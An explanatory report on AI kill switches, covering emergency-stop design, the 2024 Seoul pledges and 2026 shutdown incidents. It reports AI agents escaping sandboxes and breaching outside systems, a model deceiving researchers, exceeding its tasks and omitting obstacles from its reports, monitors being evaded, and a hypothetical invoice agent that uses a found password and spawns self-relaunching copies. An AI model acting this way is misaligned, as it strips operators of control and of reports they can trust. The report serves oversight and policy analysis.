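# AI kill switches: how they would work and whether they stay effective as AI systems become more capable

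## What an AI kill switch is and the steps it must complete

An AI kill switch is any way to stop an AI system quickly in an emergency. It can be software (a command that ends a program), hardware (a chip that will not run without permission) or an order that people carry out by hand.

The phrase "kill switch" comes from industrial machinery. It became common in debates about AI after the 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits, and returned in 2026. That July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Two days after the disclosure, two members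 of the US Congress introduced a bill to require shutdown controls, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In September, the governor of California directed a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express (2026).

### The emergency stop on a machine

Most factory machines have two ways of stopping. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, the normal stop brings a machine safely to a halt and then cuts the energy to its moving parts. The emergency stop has to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Designers will accept a ruined workpiece, or even a damaged machine, for a faster stop.

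The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015) sets out the requirements for an emergency stop. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times, override every other function and hold until a person resets it. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The person pressing the button should also not have to consider what will happen next. Engineers decide that beforehand, for instance by choosing whether to cut the power at once or slow the machine under power first, so that even a frightened bystander can press the button without hesitating.

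An emergency stop can itself break, so engineers try to make it fail-safe. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, defines a fail-safe system as one that enters a safe state, chosen in advance by its designers, when any component fails. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century railway signals, where a broken wire made the signal show "stop". The usual method is to make the unpowered state the safe one. For example, an emergency button sits in a circuit that carries current while the machine runs, so a cut wire stops the machine instead of silently disabling the button. Adding spare parts does not by itself guarantee that a system will fail safely. Even in a fail-safe system, a failure might still cause a security compromise, according to *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST.

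Even a fail-safe button leaves the machine running until somebody presses it. With a dead man's switch, the machine runs only while somebody keeps signalling that it may, so it can stop without anybody noticing a danger. The lever on a lawnmower's handle works this way, and the European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop by itself if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The switch can fail if the signal continues after the operator has stopped paying attention, or if the device doesn't work. At Waterfall, near Sydney, a train driver had a heart attack in 2003, the dead man's brake failed to stop the train, and seven people died. A common European design requires the driver to release the pedal briefly every 30 seconds, which an unconscious driver cannot do.

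The same reversal can be applied to AI systems. If an agent's passwords and access keys expire, it has to stop unless someone renews them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with valid authorization, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026). Any such scheme will occasionally stop a system unnecessarily, when a renewal arrives late or a connection drops.

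The comparison with machines understates how hard it is to stop an AI system in two ways. First, a lathe stands in one place, and ISO asks designers to decide which machinery each stop button controls partly by what an operator can see from the button, but nobody can see an AI system from any position. Second, an AI system that makes plans might work around its own kill switch, which lathe designers never had to allow for because a lathe does not make plans.

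### What there is to stop

The core of an AI system is a model, stored as files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computers can run the model. If an operator switches off every server but keeps the files, the system is only paused. The operator, or a thief who copied the files earlier, can run the model again.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A server loads the model's weights into the memory of its chips, takes in text and computes a reply piece by piece. A popular model runs on many servers at once, and a routing program sends each request to one with room, so turning off a single server changes little. The Indian Express points out that the machinery is spread over data centres around the world, with backup systems that save work in an outage. These features keep the service available to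 customers, but they also make it harder to shut down quickly.

An agent is a model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a mailbox. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The loop and the model often run in different places under different owners. For example, a customer's computer may run the loop while the developer's data centre runs the model. A kill switch can therefore act in two places. It can end the program, which stops one agent, or refuse the program's requests at the data centre, which leaves the program running with no model to direct it.

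A kill switch can also target a training run, in which many chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights. The run saves copies as it goes, so an abrupt halt loses only the work since the last save. In some training, the model attempts tasks with tools and is rewarded for success. The model already acts as an agent during these runs, so an emergency can start before the developer has released anything.

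A kill switch must also stop the processes that an agent has started, such as a scheduled job, a rented server, a rule that forwards mail, or a second agent. Scheduled jobs and forwarding rules are ordinary software that doesn't need the model, so they keep running after it stops. For machines that work together, European Union law similarly requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous.

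### Three things under one name

People use "kill switch" to mean a company's promise, a technical control or a government's power, and those arguing about one of these easily end up arguing about another.

The promise made in Seoul covers a company's decisions about whether to build a model and whether to put it into use. A company could judge a model's risks acceptable, release it in keeping with the promise, and still have no quick way to stop it once customers are using it.

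A technical control stops the AI system. One example is Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test of the product.

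A government's power is the legal authority to order a stop. The bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), treats this authority separately from the control itself. One part would require large providers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and another would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it. Both are needed because nobody can carry out an order to stop a system that has no control, and without outside authority the decision is left to a company that may lose money by stopping.

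### The five steps of a shutdown

Whichever sense people have in mind, an emergency shutdown has to get through the same sequence:

1. Someone, or some monitoring program, notices the danger.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides to do so.
3. The command goes out.
4. It takes effect on every copy.
5. The system stays off.

On a factory floor, one worker does the first three steps in a second or two, the wiring does the fourth, and a latch in the button does the fifth. With AI, a different person or company may handle each step. All five must succeed, so if each succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Real failures would not be independent, because one stolen password can make several steps fail at once.

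Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to chase missing invoices. Its staff give the agent a mailbox and an account with a cloud provider, a business that rents out computers. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the loop runs on a machine the wholesaler rents. One night the agent cannot open a folder it needs. It finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in and opens the folder. The backlog is long, so it rents three more machines, starts the same loop on each, and schedules a job to relaunch all of them every morning. The agent doesn't need to be hostile to do any of this, because each step helps it chase the invoices.

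Before an agent can be stopped, its misbehavior has to be noticed. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that monitoring should look for sudden spikes in activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission. The wholesaler's agent was refused once and then logged in with a valid password, so its later actions were recorded as an administrator's. Sherlock also recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. Staff could then see which actions came from the agent's own account, but this would not help once the agent used someone else's. AI monitors can read more of the record than people can, but they also miss things. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. By Anthropic's own account, reported by Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks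 every time and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, and an agent that makes no effort to hide may be easier to catch.

An employee who receives an alert at two in the morning may not know whether it is a false alarm, and stopping the agent could hold up payments to suppliers. It is also unclear who should decide. For AI built into business software, IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT presses the button. Machine designers have a rule that nobody should need to weigh the consequences before pressing, but it works only where someone has already made stopping safe, and few organisations that depend on an AI service could say that they have. One remedy is to make stopping the default when nobody can decide, much as a dead man's switch does. OpenAI's new procedure, as Axios describes it, requires responders to pause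 the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Once the employee decides to stop the agent, it matters where the command goes. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat only adds text for the model to read. Whether the agent then stops depends on its corrigibility, its disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Ending the program, cancelling the agent's credentials or asking the developer to refuse its requests does not depend on the model's cooperation, but these controls require logins. If the agent changed the administrator's password while it had the account, the employee is locked out and has to persuade the cloud provider's support staff that the emergency is real. The staff have good reason to be careful, because a stop command that anyone could send would let attackers switch off a business. For the same reason, the European Union requires remote-controlled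 machines to respond only to signals from their intended control units.

Suppose the command goes through and the original program ends, but three copies of the loop are still running on machines that the wholesaler does not know it rents. Every copy sends its requests to the same developer, which can cut them all off by suspending the account behind them. If the agent had instead run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) on the rented machines, the developer could do nothing and somebody would have to find each machine. Cancelling credentials can also leave a gap, since some systems keep accepting an access key they have already issued until it expires. The short-lived credentials that Sherlock recommends would shorten that gap. In all of these cases, the employee cannot tell from the command alone whether it reached everything, so the bill before the U.S.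 Congress would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order and officials to verify this.

The next morning, the scheduled job tries to launch the loops again. Cloud services may also restart a crashed program automatically, because most customers want it running again. Or a colleague might see the invoices piling up and turn the agent back on. Ending a program has no equivalent of the latch that keeps a factory stop button engaged, so somebody has to build one by deleting the schedule, canceling every credential the agent held or found, blocking automatic restarts, and deciding who may lift the block. The instructions for an industrial emergency stop call for an inspection of the machine before anyone resets it. The wholesaler's inspection would have to establish how the agent got the password, because otherwise restarting the same model with the same mailbox would recreate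 the conditions for the incident.

### The objection to the word "switch"

Critics say the "kill switch" metaphor is misleading because it suggests a single physical button, much as President Trump did when he said of dangerous AI, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios, which quotes him, says that no red button exists and that there is no single plug to pull. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends monitoring agents locally, and he sells tools for doing so. His point is sound for a switch that covers all AI everywhere, but it does not show that a developer cannot stop its own model on its own servers. The Indian Express goes further, saying that most experts consider kill switches impractical, but it cites no survey. The metaphor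 also leaves out who is watching the system, who has the right to decide and who can be reached at night.

The reply is that "kill switch" names an ability that an operator must have, whatever parts provide it. The American bill uses the phrase "technical capability" and does not describe a button. One of its sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, spoke of keeping "the capability to control the technology we build" in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Industrial usage supports the reply better than the critics acknowledge. ISO defines the emergency stop as a function and treats the button as one device for starting it, with processing and output equipment carrying it out.

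I find the reply convincing about what the term means and less so about what people hear in it.

The term "kill switch" can lead legislators to assume that a law requiring the ability to shut down an AI system will also ensure that staff are on duty at night to do it and settle who may give the order. Even for factory machinery, the European Union accepts an emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, not as a substitute for them.

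## What companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit and what followed

On May 21, 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Longterm Wiki gives a total of 20, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

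### What the companies signed

The full text of the commitments is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. They cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of their time. Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. A threshold can depend on the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing all this by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

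Under the fourth paragraph, a company whose model reaches a threshold may normally continue developing and deploying it only if the company judges that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company draws its line at a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, and its next model can do this. Instead of stopping, the company can limit who gets access, train the model to refuse such requests, assign staff to monitor how customers use it, and then estimate the risk again. If the new estimate falls below the line, the company can release the model without breaking its promise. The pledge to stop applies only if the company concludes that no safeguard would work. The company makes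 all of these judgements itself, including where to draw the line.

### How a pledge became a "kill switch"

On the day of the announcement, Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, described the "so-called kill switch" as a policy of halting development of the most advanced models once they passed certain risk thresholds. That is a fair summary of the fourth paragraph, but the headline referred to protection from "Terminator-style risks", and someone who read only the headline could easily picture a device. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* used the same image, describing companies "pulling the plug" on their systems and having to "hit the kill switch".

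No company agreed to build a means of shutting down its models. The pledge's eight paragraphs do not require companies to maintain a stop command, reach every copy of a model, keep staff on call or stop a model within a set time. Of the five steps in a shutdown, the pledge covers only the decision, and mostly decisions that a company makes before customers have the model. The rule on further deployment could arguably oblige a company to withdraw a model already in service, but it does not specify how quickly or by what means. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the pledge more narrowly. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", which leaves out development.

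### The case against the pledge and the case for it

Critics saw the agreement's weaknesses at once. Sloan pointed out that it had no legal force, defined no specific thresholds and did not bind competitors who had not signed. The lack of specific thresholds is the most serious weakness for anyone hoping the pledge would restrain companies, because a company that chooses its own threshold can set it high or move it later. Under the text, signatories' approaches "may evolve" with the science, as long as they explain the changes publicly. There is a good reason for this clause, since nobody in 2024 knew how to measure these risks well, but it also lets a company change its threshold just as a model approaches it.

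Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether companies keep their promises. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", although they should still share more with governments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* drew attention to this exception and to a promise made at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where four leading developers agreed to open their models to British government testers before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. A spokesperson for the British technology department told Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough and when the department would push for mandatory ones.

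Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop was blunter, calling the commitments "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* and complaining of vague principles such as "trustworthy" and "ethical". His complaint applies more to the general list of good practices near the start of the document than to the fourth paragraph, which states a condition and a consequence. The weakness of the fourth paragraph lies in who decides whether the condition is met.

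The pledge's supporters didn't claim it was sufficient. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher and lead author of an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks. He added, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for national regulation. On this view, a voluntary promise is valuable because journalists can hold a company to its published limit and legislators can copy that limit into law.

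For that to work, someone other than the companies must help set the limits. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and discuss proposals for them at the French summit. The two kinds of severe risk they named were help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. China joined the discussions but did not sign that statement, although a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed the companies' pledge.

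### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI tested the idea in practice in the summer of 2026. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and ranks models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model rated "Critical" in cybersecurity can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 7, after tests of an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level. The company paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

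In this case, OpenAI stopped because Astra might have crossed a threshold, which is close to what the ordinary rule in the fourth paragraph requires. But this is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments work, because OpenAI was applying a framework it had adopted before the summit.

In an earlier case, OpenAI had to halt inference by frontier models in its research clusters immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The halt covered runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff fairly quickly restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

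On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had suspended reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI attributed the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the July incident, but OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The two causes came so close together that an outsider cannot separate their effects, and a company has an obvious interest in presenting a pause as foresight.

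OpenAI wrote that stopping meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use for inference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) noted that a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure environments when the company made its announcement. A promise to stop is more credible from a company that has once accepted losses to keep it, and OpenAI did accept some losses here.

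In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when the Critical levels were still hypothetical, and that models were now approaching or reaching them. OpenAI was therefore still rewriting its rule for dangerous models when it first needed it. The "may evolve" clause allows this, and critics of self-chosen thresholds had feared it, though the changes OpenAI has described so far add requirements, such as stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

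### Anthropic takes another view

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, however, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

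OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI judged that some work could not continue until it had better safeguards, while Anthropic judged that its safeguards, properly applied, made a pause unnecessary. Both positions are compatible with the commitments, which can't be used to decide which company was right because each company measures its own risks against its own thresholds.

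Axios observed that the disagreement might also put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost and has no assurance that its rivals will wait, even if they signed the same pledge.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The incident led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, described this as the company's second pause in three months and noted that OpenAI's agents had also recently gone beyond their tasks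 on US government websites.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. By the company's own assessment, no route it found would have let agents get out easily while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed its internal systems in a separate pilot and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI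 training after security overhaul* (2026).

Incidents like these are hard to anticipate with a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns what a model can do, because much depends on what the model tends to do when something blocks it. OpenAI described one model, built to work towards a goal for long periods, that often kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models stopped at those limits and returned to the user. A company could measure the newer model's hacking skill accurately and still not foresee that it would use that skill without being asked.

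OpenAI did base its next decision on a model's behaviour. At the end of September, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short of the company's requirements for keeping to the limits of a task, getting authorization for actions and communicating with the user. OpenAI did not cite a Critical rating or an accident in the outside world as the reason. It acted on the test results before customers had the model, which is the kind of decision the Seoul pledge was meant to encourage.

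OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the company's first released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these findings from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. OpenAI said there that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also disclosed that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi credited the company for admitting the self-improvement rating but did not expect the precautions to be enough if it mattered most.

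The Seoul pledge permits release whenever the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, so releasing a model rated Critical does not by itself break the pledge. Crossing a threshold therefore does not automatically stop a release, as a switch would. In August, OpenAI stopped work because a model might be Critical, and within months it was selling a model with that rating. The company's view of its safeguards had changed. That view may be correct, but the pledge gives nobody outside the company the power to reject it.

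### The White House accord

After a summer of such incidents, pressure for binding rules grew in the United States, and the White House responded with another voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord was not a response to any company crossing a particular threshold. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, places the accord amid rising concern about the safety of AI models and growing calls for regulation.

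The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor models during training and deployment, partly to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and a committee of independent board members will review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

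The accord improves on Seoul in that an outside auditor might catch a company that misjudges its own safeguards, but it is weaker in that none of its four layers includes a promise to stop developing or deploying a dangerous model. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees are only to "aim" to meet by the January date. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all took part in the meeting with US officials, had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord is their second voluntary promise.

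OpenAI has meanwhile built something closer to a kill switch. On November 18, it published safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research to public release. It now trains its most advanced models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI has installed a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to jobs on computers the company controls.

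## Switching off a model on its developer's servers

A kill switch works best on a hosted model, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. Every request goes to a data centre, so the developer can end the service by refusing to answer. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, nearly all current AI systems run in third-party data centres, and the simplest kill switch is to disconnect users from them.

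### Cutting access and stopping the servers

A request can start in the developer's own app or in a customer's software, which reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The customer's software sends text, the name of the model to use and a key that identifies the customer's account. A program called a gateway checks the key and the account's limits, then passes the request to a server that has the model's weights in memory.

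The operator cuts access by changing the gateway's rules. Cancelling a key stops replies to one customer's software, and removing the model from the list of available models stops replies to everyone. The change has to reach the gateways in every region, and each gateway will let requests through until it updates. Replies already in progress may also finish unless the operator cuts them off.

Closing the developer's own gateway is usually not enough, because cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell access to the same models through their own gateways, which must close too. Some customers don't know which model they are using, because their software requests an alias, such as "latest", that points to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to check aliases, routing rules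 and vendors' documentation after a withdrawal, since a vendor might keep sending requests to the suspended model until the customer intervenes.

Refusing customers' requests leaves the servers running with the weights in the chips' memory, and the developer's own staff may still be able to use the model. To stop inference altogether, the operator has to instruct the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, to run no copies of the model. Killing the server programs one by one would not work, because the scheduler would treat each loss as a crash and start a replacement. Large data centres usually have their own schedulers, so the operator sends the order to each one and checks that each reports zero copies. If a site has lost its connection, somebody there has to stop the model by hand.

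A training run is easier to find because it occupies a known block of chips. It is also easier to stall, because the chips usually each process a share of the data and then exchange results before starting the next step, so losing a few can hold up the rest. To halt a run cleanly, the operator signals it to finish its current step, save a checkpoint and exit. The checkpoint holds the weights, the run's position in the data and the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. In an emergency, the operator can stop the run without saving, which loses half an hour of work on average if the run saves once an hour.

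Large training runs often restart automatically after hardware failures, so the operator must cancel the job as well as end its programs. If the model was learning to use tools, the operator must separately stop the machines where it used them. The saved checkpoint is a complete copy of the model that caused the alarm, so someone has to decide who may load it again.

### What carries on afterwards

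Suppose a developer withdraws a model while a customer's agent is halfway through a job, and the model's last reply contained an instruction to make a payment. The agent's loop runs on the customer's machine, so it can still make the payment. When it then requests the next step from the model, it receives an error. Depending on how its programmer wrote it, the loop stops, retries every few minutes or switches to another model.

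Stopping the model cannot recall a payment or an email it has already sent, and stopping it at the wrong moment can cause more damage. If an agent has taken a database offline to upgrade it, stopping the agent then will leave the database offline. The alternative, also used for factory machines, is a slower, controlled stop, in which the operator lets the agent finish or undo its current step. This makes sense only if that step is not the dangerous one.

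Programs that the agent started can also keep running after it is switched off. Operators can limit this by running the agent inside a container, an isolated environment that they can delete along with everything in it. Deleting the container does not stop programs on other machines or jobs that the agent has scheduled with an outside service.

Credentials also stay valid after the agent stops, so any leftover program that has them can keep using them. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload its own identity on the cloud platform. Staff can then revoke that identity's access to particular resources. This also blocks leftover programs that use the same identity, but staff must still change any other password the agent found.

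Several companies now sell tools for stopping individual AI agents. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch lets a customer's security team stop an agent where it is running, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Nvidia launched Sentry in September 2026 to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected that stopping an agent is the easy part and that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The software company Kiteworks, which has a commercial interest in concern about AI security, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. It found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time, more than the 60 percent it had forecast, according to ITPro's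 *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

### From throttling to full shutdown

An operator who suspects a problem does not have to stop everything. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle or suspend a system as well as shut it down. Such a graduated response could have the following levels:

| Level | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Requests above a set rate | The model and every agent, at a slower pace |
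| Removing tools | One ability, such as web access or running code | The model's replies, and programs already started |
| Suspending an account | All requests from one customer | The service for everyone else, and the customer's own programs |
| Withdrawing the model | All customers' requests | Possibly the servers and the developer's internal use; agents that switch to another model |
| Stopping inference and training | Every copy the developer runs | Saved weights, copies held by others, and whatever agents left behind |
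| Cutting a data centre's power | Everything in the building | Other data centres, and the files on disk |

Throttling a model gives staff time to review its actions. An agent limited to ten actions an hour is much easier to follow than one that takes a thousand, but a single harmful action can still get through. Removing the model's tools is more useful when the danger comes from what it can access.

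In a fast-moving incident, halting jobs broadly and then restoring them gradually, as OpenAI did in July, is safer than escalating one level at a time, which gives the problem longer to spread. If the alarm is weak or the harm would come slowly, starting with a throttle causes less disruption.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to use one of the higher levels. On June 9, the company had released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend their software against attack. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with additional safeguards, including some against its use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's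 chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get the government's permission before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American citizens.

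Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A payment card or an internet address does not establish citizenship, and a business may use one API key for staff of many nationalities. Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so that it could ask for identity documents in some cases, but Gizmodo judged in *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* that this was unlikely to bring the model back. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a single telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The gateway could identify that company's account but had no record of users' nationalities.

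The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The monitoring service IsDown lists the company's notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Eastern (00:50 UTC). At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Herrera and Nolan report that the models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The notices do not show how much of that time engineers needed and how much the company spent deciding how to comply.

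Customers lost the two models without warning but kept Anthropic's others, including Claude Opus 4.8. The immediate damage was small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) doubted that any European company had yet built its whole business around the models. About an hour after the suspension notice, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8. Displaced customers may have overloaded it, but Anthropic gave no cause when it reported the errors, and it had reported similar ones earlier that week. People defending software also lost Mythos 5 as a tool. By the following Monday, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the government reverse the order, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce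 over Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Anthropic disputed that there was an emergency. It tested the technique that Amazon had reported and found that less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result. On the night of the shutdown, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others suspected a political motive, because the company had been fighting the Pentagon over contract terms.

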